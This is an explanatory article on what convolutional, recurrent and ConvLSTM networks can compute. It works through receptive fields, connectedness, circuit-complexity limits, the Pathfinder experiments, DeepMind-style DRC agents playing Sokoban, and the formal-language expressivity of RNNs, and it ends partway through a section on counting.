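# What convolutional and recurrent neural networks can and cannot represent: computation, planning and the question of intentions

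## What are convolutional, recurrent and recurrent convolutional networks built to do?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. It repeats this over several layers to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights, usually in small steps that reduce some measure of error. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, every unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer, so the network's structure contains no assumptions about what the inputs are.

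A convolutional network is designed on the assumption that its input is a grid and that a local pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears. A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same rule at every step. Recurrent convolutional networks combine the two ideas. In 2026, convolutional layers are still commonly used for images and other gridded data, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes their suitability to their local connections and shared weights. The recurrent convolutional networks that play puzzle games are mostly research systems.

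### Convolution

Take a 4 × 4 picture that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a 2 × 2 filter, also known as a kernel:

```
picture       filter      output
0 0 1 1       -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1       -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1                   0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

To apply the filter, we place it over the top left corner of the picture, multiply each of its four numbers by the picture number underneath, and add the products. The sum there is 0. One column to the right it is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and one column further it is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Repeating this at every position gives the 3 × 3 output, which is large exactly where dark meets bright, so this filter detects vertical edges. In a real network, training determines the filter's numbers.

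Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe a convolution as a linear transformation that is sparse (only a few inputs feed each output) and reuses its weights. A fully connected layer from 16 inputs to 9 outputs has 144 weights. In their example, a convolution with the same inputs and outputs also has a 9 × 16 weight matrix, but 108 entries are fixed at zero and the other 36 are copies of four numbers. A fully connected layer of the same size can therefore compute anything the convolutional layer can. Weight sharing only restricts what the layer can compute, so any benefit comes from making training easier.

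The restriction gives convolution a symmetry called translation equivariance, which means that when the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount. If the edge in the picture moves one column to the right, each output row changes from 0 2 0 to 0 0 2. A pooling layer replaces each patch of the grid with a single number, often the maximum. The maximum over the whole 3 × 3 output is 2 for both pictures, so it shows that there is an edge but no longer shows where. This property is called invariance, and pooling over small patches provides it only for small shifts. Invariance is useful for deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, but it can be harmful in a puzzle where a difference of one square can lose the game.

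A filter of width k turns a grid of width i into one of width i − k + 1, so the grid shrinks at each layer. Padding surrounds the input with p rings of zeros and makes the output width i − k + 2p + 1. A 3 × 3 filter with one ring of padding therefore keeps the size constant, which is necessary in a network that feeds its output back into itself. With padding, however, equivariance no longer holds exactly near the border. Real layers work with many grids at once, called channels. For each output channel, the layer applies a separate filter to each input channel and sums the results, so a layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights, whatever the size of the picture.

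### Recurrence and the LSTM

A recurrent network keeps a state h, a list of numbers that it updates each time an input x arrives:

h' = f(Wx + Uh + b)

Here W and U are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, f is a non-linear function and h' is the new state. The weights are the same at every step, so the same network can process ten inputs or ten thousand. In a small example, the state is one number that starts at 0, W = U = 1, b = −0.5, and f returns 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise. The state stays at 0 until the first input of 1 arrives and is 1 from then on, so it records whether the network has received a 1.

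Setting such weights by hand is easy. Training them over long sequences is hard, because the error signal has to travel back through every step, and each step multiplies it by roughly the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, fifty steps leave about half a percent of the signal. With 1.1 it grows more than a hundredfold. The first of these troubles, the vanishing gradient, is the reason Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997. It adds a second state, the memory cell c, and regulates the traffic in and out of it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step:

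```
f  = σ(Wf x + Uf h + bf)       forget gate
i  = σ(Wi x + Ui h + bi)       input gate
o  = σ(Wo x + Uo h + bo)       output gate
g  = tanh(Wg x + Ug h + bg)    candidate content
c' = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g
h' = o ⊙ tanh(c')
```

The letter f now stands for a gate, σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh does the same for −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate's name is misleading, since a value near 1 means the cell keeps its content. If c is 0.8, f is 1 and i is 0, the cell still holds 0.8 after the update, and continues to hold it as long as the gates keep those values. The line for c' also explains the gain in training, because the error signal along the cell shrinks only by the factor f at each step. If f is 0.99, about 60% of the signal survives fifty steps.

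### The ConvLSTM

An LSTM can process a series of maps if someone flattens each map into a long list first, but then the wiring no longer reflects which squares are neighbours. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, ran into this with rainfall. Working with the Hong Kong Observatory, they wanted to predict the next few hours of rain from a sequence of radar maps. Their solution was to make the inputs, gates, cell and state all into grids with channels, and to replace each matrix product by a convolution, written \*:

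```
f  = σ(Wf * X + Uf * H + bf)
i  = σ(Wi * X + Ui * H + bi)
o  = σ(Wo * X + Uo * H + bo)
C' = f ⊙ C + i ⊙ tanh(Wg * X + Ug * H + bg)
H' = o ⊙ tanh(C')
```

(In their version, an extra term makes the gates also depend directly on the cell state.) The new state at a square depends on the input and the old state in a small neighbourhood of that square, so information can spread across the map one neighbourhood per step.

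On the radar data, the ConvLSTM outperformed both a fully connected LSTM and the observatory's own forecasting algorithm. To see why, a synthetic test is more informative. Shi and colleagues gave networks ten frames of two handwritten digits bouncing around a square and trained them to predict the next ten. A fully connected LSTM with 143 million weights reached an error of 4,832, and a three-layer ConvLSTM with 7.6 million reached 3,671, but the ConvLSTM also had a much larger state. A comparison between two-layer ConvLSTMs better isolates the effect of the filters between successive states. With 5 × 5 filters the error was 3,734. With 1 × 1 filters between states, and wider input filters to keep the number of weights similar, it was 4,783. The 1 × 1 filters prevent a grid square's state from reaching its neighbours, and with them the ConvLSTM lost nearly all its advantage over the fully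 connected LSTM.

Recurrent convolutional networks have been used for forecasting, vision and grid games. Vision researchers have built versions with feedback, in which the output of later layers can revise how earlier layers respond to the same image. Of the three uses, only grid games raise the question of whether the networks plan.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player wins by getting every box onto a target. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving onto a box's square pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules in full.

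The last rule makes the game hard. To push a box left, the player must stand to its right, and the square on its left must be free. If a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, the walls block any push up or left. To push it right or down, the player would have to stand where the walls are. The box can never move again, so unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, possibly dozens of moves before the game ends. A box against a long straight wall can be pushed along the wall but never away from it. For boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

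Most of this research uses levels from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind generated with a program. Each level has four boxes on a 10 × 10 board whose outer ring is wall, so the playable area is 8 × 8.

### DRC(3,3), part by part

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan without any component designed for planning, and tested it on Sokoban, mazes, a key-and-lock puzzle, a small version of Pac-Man and five Atari games. A DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs them N times for every action. The most closely studied copy is a DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained at the research organisation FAR.AI and described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Its input is a 10 × 10 image with one coloured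 pixel for each square of the Sokoban board.

The encoder's two convolutional layers use 4 × 4 filters to turn the three colour channels into 32. No non-linear function separates the layers, so together they amount to one larger convolution.

The network has three ConvLSTM layers, each with 32 channels and 3 × 3 filters. Each layer's state has the same 10 × 10 layout as the board. Every layer receives the encoded image, the current output of the layer below, and its own previous output.

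A tick is one pass through the network's three layers. The network makes three ticks on the same image before each move, so it performs nine layers of computation in sequence with only three layers' weights. The state then carries over to the next move.

**Feedback.** The first layer has no layer below it. In that place it receives the output of the third layer from the previous tick.

**Pool-and-inject.** A 3 × 3 filter moves information one square at a time, which is slow on a board ten squares wide. So the network also takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines them, and sends the result to every square at the next tick. This is fast, but the summary leaves out where each maximum occurred.

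**Boundary channel.** An extra grid with ones around the edge and zeros inside marks where the board stops, which convolutions alone would register poorly.

After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's output into 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers and feeds them to a dense (fully connected) layer of 256 units. It uses the dense layer's output to compute a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

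Multiplying out these sizes reproduces the total of 1,285,125 parameters that Taufeeque and colleagues report:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 17,984 |
| Three ConvLSTM layers (148,800 each) | 446,400 |
| Dense layer of 256 units | 819,456 |
| Outputs for the move and the expected reward | 1,285 |

A single dense layer at the end therefore makes up almost two thirds of the network. It is also the only part that limits the network to one board size, because it has exactly 3,200 inputs. The convolutional core would run on a board of any shape.

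Gating seems essential to the DRC, but long storage in the memory cell, which the LSTM was invented to provide, seems much less so. When Guez and colleagues tried simpler layers, training was unstable without any gates, but a version with an output gate and no memory cell did nearly as well as the full one, with half the parameters per layer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something similar inside the trained network. Holding the forget gate at its average value at the first tick of each move lowered performance by under 3%, and doing the same to the memory cell lowered it by about 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state, or to any other gate, left no level solved. This network also uses tanh in the output gate where the standard LSTM uses σ, which lets the gate reverse the sign of what it passes on.

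The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so it received rewards for its moves but no description of the rules. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target. It also lost 0.1 points per step, ten times the penalty used by Guez and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues, so it lost 5 points over a fifty-move solution instead of 0.5. This difference matters when comparing how long these agents delay.

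### Representing, learning and generalising

People often conflate three different questions in claims about what such a network "can" do. The terms used in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) help separate them. An architecture defines a set of functions, one for each setting of the weights. A learning algorithm takes training data and picks one function from that set. The chosen function generalises if it does about as well on new data as on the training data.

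A network can represent a solution to Sokoban if some setting of its weights plays the game correctly. Proofs about architectures concern whether such a setting exists. A proof that none exists means no amount of training will produce a solution, but training may never find a setting even when one is proved to exist. For example, Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks repeatedly on only 1,000 levels, and these networks solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more levels did. Better weights surely existed, since DRC(3,3) trained on 900,000 levels solved 99% of levels it had never met. Guez and colleagues attribute the result to the small set having too few easy levels to start from, so that the agent seldom had the successes it would learn from.

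A network can learn its training levels and still generalise poorly. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(1,1) had a success rate 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 6.5 points for the larger DRC(3,3), even though a larger network might be expected to memorise more and generalise worse. How much an architecture can represent is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on new inputs.

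Another four-box level from the same generator is "new" in the mild sense that Berner and colleagues define. A level with seven boxes, or a board twice as wide, comes from outside the training distribution, and good results on the first kind of level are weak evidence of good results on the second. DRC(3,3) cannot run on a 12 × 12 board because its dense layer has no weights for the extra squares, so its failure there is no evidence about what the ConvLSTM layers have learned.

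## What can a convolutional network of fixed depth not compute?

A convolutional network with no dense layer can run on a board of any size, but each output depends on only a limited patch of the board. The network's depth and filter width fix the size of that patch. This limit gives a simple way to prove that no setting of the weights can compute certain functions.

### The receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. In the first layer, a k × k filter gives each unit a field of side k. A unit in the second layer sums over a k × k block of first-layer units, and each of their fields lies one square along from the last, so its own field has side k + (k − 1). Every further layer adds another k − 1. After L layers at stride 1, where the filter moves one square at a time, the side is

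1 + L(k − 1)

For 3 × 3 filters this makes 7 after three layers and 21 after ten.

Suppose a unit at the player's square P has to report whether the corridor to its right ends in a target (T) or a wall (#):

```
board A    P . . . . T
board B    P . . . . #
```

The end of the corridor is five squares away, and three layers of 3 × 3 filters reach only three squares to each side. Every first-layer unit that feeds into the answer therefore sums the same numbers for both boards. The second and third layers then also get the same inputs, so the network gives the same answer for both boards and is wrong about one of them. Two more layers would let the network tell these boards apart, but the deeper network would fail in the same way if the corridor were one square longer.

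A stride of 2 widens the field faster than adding layers does, because neighbouring outputs then lie two input squares apart and every later filter spans twice the distance. Three such layers of 3 × 3 filters have a field of side 15, and ten have one of side 2,047. Each layer also halves the width of the grid, which lowers the resolution. After three layers, neighbouring outputs are eight squares apart, which is a drawback in a game where one square matters. Pooling with a stride also widens the field and lowers the resolution.

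Dilation widens the receptive field without reducing resolution. It spaces out the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter, and if the spacing doubles from layer to layer, three layers also give a receptive field 15 wide, with no extra weights. But the third layer samples only nine points of a 9 × 9 window, so it receives information about the points in between only as summarized by the layers below.

A network that uses only these devices still has a receptive field of fixed size, which a large enough board will exceed. A dense layer removes this bound, but it needs many more weights and works for only one board size, as already seen in DRC(3,3). Pooling over the whole board, as in the DRC's pool-and-inject, needs far fewer weights and works at any board size, but it discards information about where features are.

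### Distant squares count for less

Inside the receptive field, influence is very uneven. Take three layers with filters of width 3 on a single row, and count the routes by which each of the seven input squares can reach the output:

```
1  3  6  7  6  3  1
```

On a two-dimensional grid the counts multiply, so the central square has 49 routes and a corner square has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) developed this observation into a theory in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, and defined the effective receptive field as the region where this influence is not negligible.

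If all weights are equal and there is no non-linear function, the derivative is proportional to the number of routes. With n layers of k × k filters, the distribution of routes approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12). For 3 × 3 filters and 25 layers, the full field is 51 squares wide and the standard deviation is about 4, so nearly all the influence comes from a middle region about 16 squares wide. With 100 layers, the full field is 201 squares wide and the middle region about 33. Quadrupling the depth therefore only doubles the effective width and halves its share of the full field.

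For random weights, the same calculation applies to the variance of the derivative. Luo and colleagues tested common non-linear functions and found that the shape stayed roughly Gaussian. They measured an effective width that grew as depth to the power 0.56, while the theory predicts 0.5.

Training widens the effective field, but it stays smaller than the theoretical one. One of the study's networks classified 32 × 32 images and had a theoretical field of 74 × 74, but even after training its effective field did not cover the whole image. Another network, which labelled street scenes, had a theoretical field 505 pixels across, and training widened its effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150.

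These results describe the weights that networks tend to have, and they don't further limit what a network can represent. A filter with a single 1 on its right-hand side and zeros elsewhere copies the value of the neighbouring square exactly, so L such layers can carry a value across L squares. But training starts far from such filters, so a network may fail to learn a dependence that is well within its receptive field.

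### Telling positions apart

Translation equivariance imposes a different limit. On an endless grid, or one whose edges wrap around, shifting an empty board changes nothing, so the shift must leave the network's output unchanged too. The output therefore has the same value at every square. However deep the network is, it cannot single out one square of an empty board, such as the top left.

Real boards have edges, and padding makes the edges detectable. Take a row of six ones with a zero beyond each end, and sum every square with its two neighbours:

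```
2  3  3  3  3  2
```

Subtracting 3 leaves a mark on the two end squares and zeros elsewhere. Later layers can move each mark inwards, one square per layer. In *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, Hwang and Kang (2022) show that n layers with filters of width 3 can single out any of the n − 1 squares nearest either end, to any accuracy. On a row of ten, six layers are enough to give every square its own marker. On a row of a hundred, a three-layer network must apply exactly the same rule to the middle 94 squares.

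Zero padding helps only if the values next to it are nonzero. On an all-zero input, the network's first layer has to add a constant to create that contrast. The DRC's boundary channel supplies the contrast directly, and the ring of walls around a Boxoban level provides a similar clue in the image. In both cases, the information still has to travel inwards from the edge.

### Universal approximation

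Universal approximation theorems seem to contradict these limits. A class of networks has the universal approximation property if, for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs and any margin of error, some network in the class approximates the function to within that margin everywhere on the set. Hwang and Kang prove that networks made only of convolutional layers with zero padding have this property. These networks take a grid and return a grid of the same size. Most earlier theorems added a dense layer or covered only equivariant functions.

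In the proof for a row of d squares, convolutions produce shifted copies of the input, and a non-polynomial activation function lets the network approximate products of these copies, such as x₁x₂x₃ at the second square. Because the weights are shared, the same filters also produce x₂x₃x₄ at the third square, x₃x₄x₅ at the fourth, and so on. Multiplying by a marker for the second square, built from the padding as above, removes the products at the other squares. Adding up such terms gives any polynomial at any square, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region.

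The theorem also gives the minimum depth. For filters of width 3 and a row of d squares, with d at least four, it is d − 1 layers. That many are necessary because the leftmost output may have to depend on the rightmost input, which is d − 1 steps away. Hwang and Kang's contribution is the proof that d − 1 layers are also enough. A row of three squares, however, needs three layers. Two would give a large enough receptive field, but the equivariance that remains at that depth still ties the first and second outputs together.

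So the universal approximation theorem is consistent with the receptive-field bound and even relies on it. The corridor argument shows that any fixed network fails on some board, whereas the theorem lets us choose the network after the board size is fixed, with 9 layers for a row of ten and 99 for a row of a hundred.

The first theorem also puts no limit on the number of channels. A second theorem by Hwang and Kang limits it to the number of input channels plus the number of output channels plus two, but puts no limit on the depth. Either way, the network may be very large. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 10 × 10 black-and-white pictures, about 10³⁰, and both theorems allow a network that stores the right answer for each of them.

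Sharir and Shashua (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning*, show how much a network's size can matter. They compared networks whose filters move by their full width, so that neighbouring patches never overlap, with networks whose patches do overlap. Both kinds are universal, but a non-overlapping network may have to be exponentially larger to match what an overlapping one computes. The proof is for a simplified relative of convolutional networks that multiplies values where an ordinary network would apply a non-linear function. Sharir and Shashua support the extension to ordinary networks with image-classification experiments.

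### Connectedness

A figure made of black squares is connected if one can walk from any black square to any other by stepping between black neighbours. Removing a square from the middle of a long winding line cuts the figure in two unless another path, possibly far from that square, connects the two sides.

Connectedness was Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's main example in their study of perceptrons, the simple learning machines of the 1950s and 1960s. A perceptron applies many small yes-or-no tests to a picture, adds up the results with weights, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defines the order of a property as the smallest k such that a perceptron can recognise it with tests that each depend on at most k points. Some properties of whole figures have a low order. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure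 can be tested by looking for two points inside it whose midpoint is outside. Connectedness has no finite order. For any k, tests on k points will fail once the grid is large enough. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) made the result famous.

If each test is confined to a small patch, four figures are enough to prove the point. Each has three long bars, and a link at each end joins either the top two or the bottom two:

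```
A            B            C            D
#########    #########    #########    #########
#.......#    #........    ........#    .........
#########    #########    #########    #########
.........    ........#    #........    #.......#
#########    #########    #########    #########
```

B and C are connected, while A and D are each in two pieces. If the bars are so long that no patch reaches both ends, the perceptron's total is a sum of contributions from the left end, the middle and the right end. A and D together have the same left and right ends as B and C, so the totals for A and D add up to the same number as the totals for B and C. But to recognize connectedness, the perceptron would need both B and C to have totals above the threshold and neither A nor D to, which is impossible. Minsky and Papert's theorem is stronger, because it also covers tests on k squares scattered anywhere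 in the picture.

Holes cause the difficulty. The number of black squares, minus the number of neighbouring black pairs, plus the number of solid 2 × 2 blocks, always equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. This total is 1 for all four figures, since A and D have two pieces and one hole, while B and C have one piece and no holes. When a picture is guaranteed to have no holes, the total is the number of pieces, so perceptrons can recognise connectedness in such pictures. In *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, Doroudi describes this result of Minsky and Papert's as less well known and a surprise to them at the time.

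A modern network can do more with its local evidence than add it up and compare the total with a threshold. For the four figures above, it could pool the evidence over the board and use a few more layers to work out whether the two links match. But this method fails on larger figures. One board could have A far above D and another B far above C, each with a long vertical line from the middle of the upper figure's bottom bar to the middle of the lower figure's top bar. The board with B and C is then connected, and the other is in three pieces. If the boards are large enough, both contain the same small patches in the same numbers. A fixed stack of convolutions followed by a sum or maximum over the whole board therefore gives identical results for both, so no later layer can distinguish them.

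### Fixed depth and the conjecture about circuits

This argument does not cover a network with a dense layer, which can weight every position differently. The known limit for such networks depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs, each 0 or 1, reaches a set value. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth is the same for all input sizes and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input. At finite precision, a few layers of threshold gates can compute the output of one neural unit. A family of networks with fixed depth and polynomially many units, one network for each board size, can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever combination of convolution, pooling, dilation and dense layers it uses. This class is larger than the class of problems solvable by perceptrons whose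 tests each cover only part of the picture. For example, a shallow threshold circuit can compute parity, which is whether the number of black squares is odd, but a perceptron needs a test that covers the whole picture.

The comparison class is NC¹, which contains the problems solvable by circuits that are built from two-input logic gates and have depth that grows with the logarithm of the input size. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

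Allender, Barrington and colleagues show in *Grid Graph Reachability Problems* that deciding whether a path joins two marked points of a grid is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. Their proof turns logical formulas into mazes, with true constants as open passages and false ones as blocked passages. For "a and b", it places two mazes one after the other, so a path must cross both. For "a or b", it places them side by side, so crossing either is enough. The maze has a path from corner to corner exactly when the formula is true. A formula nested d levels deep gives a maze of side 2^(d+1). A fixed-depth circuit that solved mazes of every size could therefore evaluate formulas nested to any depth.

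It follows that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no family of fixed-depth, polynomial-size networks can decide reachability on grids of every size. The theorem concerns whether two marked points are connected, which is a slightly different question from whether a whole figure is connected. It does not rule out a network for any single board size, since universal approximation guarantees that one exists. The networks also need not be very deep, because a depth that grows with the square of the logarithm of the board size is known to be enough.

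A step-by-step procedure can easily determine whether two points in a maze are connected. If both points are on the outer edge, it can follow the wall from one of them, remembering little more than its current position. Minsky and Papert suspected in 1967 that connectedness was much easier to compute sequentially than in parallel. A sequential method could trace paths through the figure, while a parallel method could test all possible dividing curves at once, which they expected to require an extremely large amount of computation.

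### The Pathfinder experiments

In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this difficulty appears in trained networks. Each of their Pathfinder images is 150 × 150 pixels and shows two long, curved, dashed paths, shorter distractors and two white circles. The network has to decide whether the circles are at the two ends of one path or on different paths. Every image contains two long paths and two circles, so counting them does not help. The three datasets had paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, and each contained a million images, 900,000 of them for training.

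Fifteen feedforward networks, which pass each image through their layers once, had one, three or five feature-extraction layers and filters from 10 × 10 to 20 × 20. The one-layer networks did no better than chance on paths of 9 or 14 dashes. The three-layer networks could handle 9 dashes, except those with the smallest filters, but they improved little on 14. Only the five-layer network with the largest filters came close to solving the longest paths, and it learned slowly. At stride 1, five layers of 20 × 20 filters have a receptive field 96 pixels wide, compared with 46 for 10 × 10 filters. This ranking would be expected if small receptive fields were a large part of the problem.

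The hGRU, proposed by Linsley and colleagues, applies a single gated convolutional layer repeatedly to the same image. With eight repetitions it was almost perfect at all three lengths. It needed at least four repetitions for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14, so the computation required grew with the length of the path. A standard gated recurrent layer that also ran for eight steps did worse, so repetition alone did not explain the hGRU's success.

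The experiments do not show that feedforward networks cannot trace contours. A 152-layer residual network (a very deep design with shortcuts between layers) solved the task, although versions with 18 and 50 layers did not. So did three networks designed to label every pixel of an image. At a fixed image size this is what the theory allows, and the difference was in cost:

| Network | Longest paths (14 dashes) | Parameters relative to the hGRU |
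|---|---|---|
| hGRU, one layer, 8 steps | solved | 1 |
| Fully convolutional network | solved | 200 |
| U-Net | solved | over 350 |
| SegNet | high accuracy | 400 |
| 152-layer residual network | solved | nearly 1,000 |

All these figures are from 2018 and reflect the best of five training runs for each network. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) used a harder version of the task, with contours of 14, 20 or 25 dashes, in which the network had to mark every pixel of the contour attached to a white dot. Recurrent convolutional networks solved it easily by learning to trace the contour step by step from one end to the other.

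## Which patterns can a recurrent network recognise, and which are out of reach?

A recurrent network performs another round of computation for each input, so it is not limited by a fixed depth as a stack of convolutions is. Its state, however, has a fixed size, so it must store what it keeps of a long sequence in just as many numbers as it uses for a short one.

Researchers usually study this limit using formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A network recognises a language if it can read any string one symbol at a time and then correctly output whether the string belongs to the set. The simplest machine used for comparison is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. The Turing machine, at the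 other extreme, also has an unlimited tape to write on and can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, while Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that they are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are weaker than Turing machines. Both theorems are correct, but their proofs assume different kinds of arithmetic, as Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) explain in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*.

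### A Turing machine in a few numbers

Siegelmann and Sontag's construction replaces the tape with two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols in which a machine can access only the top one. The machine can read that symbol, remove it (pop), or add a new one above it (push). The first stack holds everything to the left of the machine's current position on the tape, and the second holds the rest. To move one square to the right, the machine pops a symbol from the second stack and pushes it onto the first.

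Each stack then becomes a single number v between 0 and 1. In base 4, the digits after the point list the stack from the top down, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, provides a version of the construction that runs on an ordinary computer, with these operations:

```
push a:   v' = (v + 2a + 1) / 4
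pop:      v' = 4v - 2·top - 1
```

Starting from an empty stack, two pushes and a pop give:

```
operation    v         in base 4
start        0         0
push 1       0.75      0.3
push 0       0.4375    0.13
pop          0.75      0.3
```

The unused digits 0 and 2 make the top symbol easy to read. If the top symbol is 0, v is below 1/2, and if it is 1, v is at least 3/4. The network's non-linear function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to that range. σ(4v − 2) therefore equals the top symbol. In ordinary binary, stacks with different tops could have values arbitrarily close together, and no fixed weight could separate them all.

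The same function lets the network choose between operations. If s is 1 when the machine should push and 0 otherwise, σ(push(v) + s − 1) equals the pushed stack when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0. The network does this for every operation and adds up the results. Siegelmann and Sontag needed about 1,000 units for a network that can compute anything computable. Its running time is proportional to that of the machine it simulates.

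The construction depends on unlimited precision and the exact clipping of σ, two assumptions that practical networks don't meet. Every push adds a base-4 digit, or two bits, so the precision has to grow with the memory that the simulated machine uses. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 pushes. According to Korsky and Berwick, the original authors acknowledge that their method fails if σ is replaced with a smooth function such as tanh.

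The second assumption is unlimited time. The network first reads the whole input into one number and then keeps running, with no new input, until the simulated machine halts. In most applications, a network takes one step per symbol and has to answer when the input ends. Weiss and colleagues point out that a Turing machine restricted in this way can use no more tape than the length of the input, and that limit alone rules out many computations. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) cautions that the "linear time" of the 1992 theorem is linear in the simulated machine's running time, which may be far longer than the input, and not in the length of the input.

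### Finite precision leaves a finite automaton

A recurrent network with m units, each stored in k bits, has at most 2^(mk) states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next input symbol. The network is therefore a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages.

Korsky and Berwick also prove the converse, that a finite-precision network can recognise every regular language. Their network uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. It has one unit for each pair of a symbol and an automaton state. The unit for (x, q) is 1 when the network has just read x and the automaton is now in state q, and 0 otherwise. It receives 1 if the current symbol is x, another 1 if the previous state leads to q on reading x, and a constant −1, so the sum is positive only if both conditions hold. An automaton with 10 states and 2 symbols needs 20 units.

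Parity is a small example. The network has to report whether it has read an odd number of 1s, so a single bit h is enough memory, and each input x should change it to |h − x|. Two ReLU units can compute this:

```
u' = ReLU(u + v - x)
v' = ReLU(x - u - v)
```

The bit is u + v. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, it takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1 in turn. All the numbers are 0 or 1, so rounding never affects them and the network works for strings of any length.

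A finite number of states can still be very large. A network with a hundred 32-bit units has up to 2^3200 states, about 10^963. The theorem shows that such a network must fail on some string if the language is not regular, but this string could be longer than any real input. The string length at which a network first fails depends on how it uses its states.

### How the arithmetic decides the answer

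Nowak and colleagues treat the arithmetic as part of the network's definition. An arithmetic model specifies which values exist, which operations apply to them, and how to bring a result back into the permitted set. A single unit that adds 1 at every step shows how much this matters:

| Arithmetic | What happens to h' = h + 1, starting from 0 |
|---|---|
| Unlimited integers or fractions | h counts forever, using more and more memory |
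| 32-bit floating point | h stops at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 |
| 8-bit unsigned integers, clamped | h stops at 255 |
| 8-bit unsigned integers, wrap-around | h returns to 0 after 255 and starts again |

A 32-bit floating-point number has too few significant digits to represent 2²⁴ + 1, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. An integer that wraps around at 256 also loses the exact count, but it always retains the count modulo 256, and therefore the parity.

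Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. So a proof that regroups terms freely, as is valid with exact fractions, may not hold on a real processor. Many earlier analyses treated floating point as exact arithmetic with a small error. Nowak and colleagues reject this approach for formal languages, because the errors can accumulate without bound over strings of unlimited length.

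Their alternative is to study the maps that the formulas produce instead of the formulas themselves. Each input symbol defines a map that sends every state of a layer to some state, and a string of symbols applies these maps in order. To recognise parity, a network must swap two groups of states each time it reads a 1, however many 1s it reads. If no layer can keep up this swapping under the chosen arithmetic, no stack of these layers can recognise parity. The same method applies to other languages.

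### Counting

The language aⁿbⁿ contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton recognises it. Because an automaton has finitely many states, it must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's, say i and j. It then either accepts both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or rejects both, although only the first belongs to the language.

A network with a counter can recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b, and accepting if the result is 0. It must also remember whether it has read a b, to reject any later a. Weiss and colleagues examined which recurrent designs can implement this counter with finite precision and one step per symbol.

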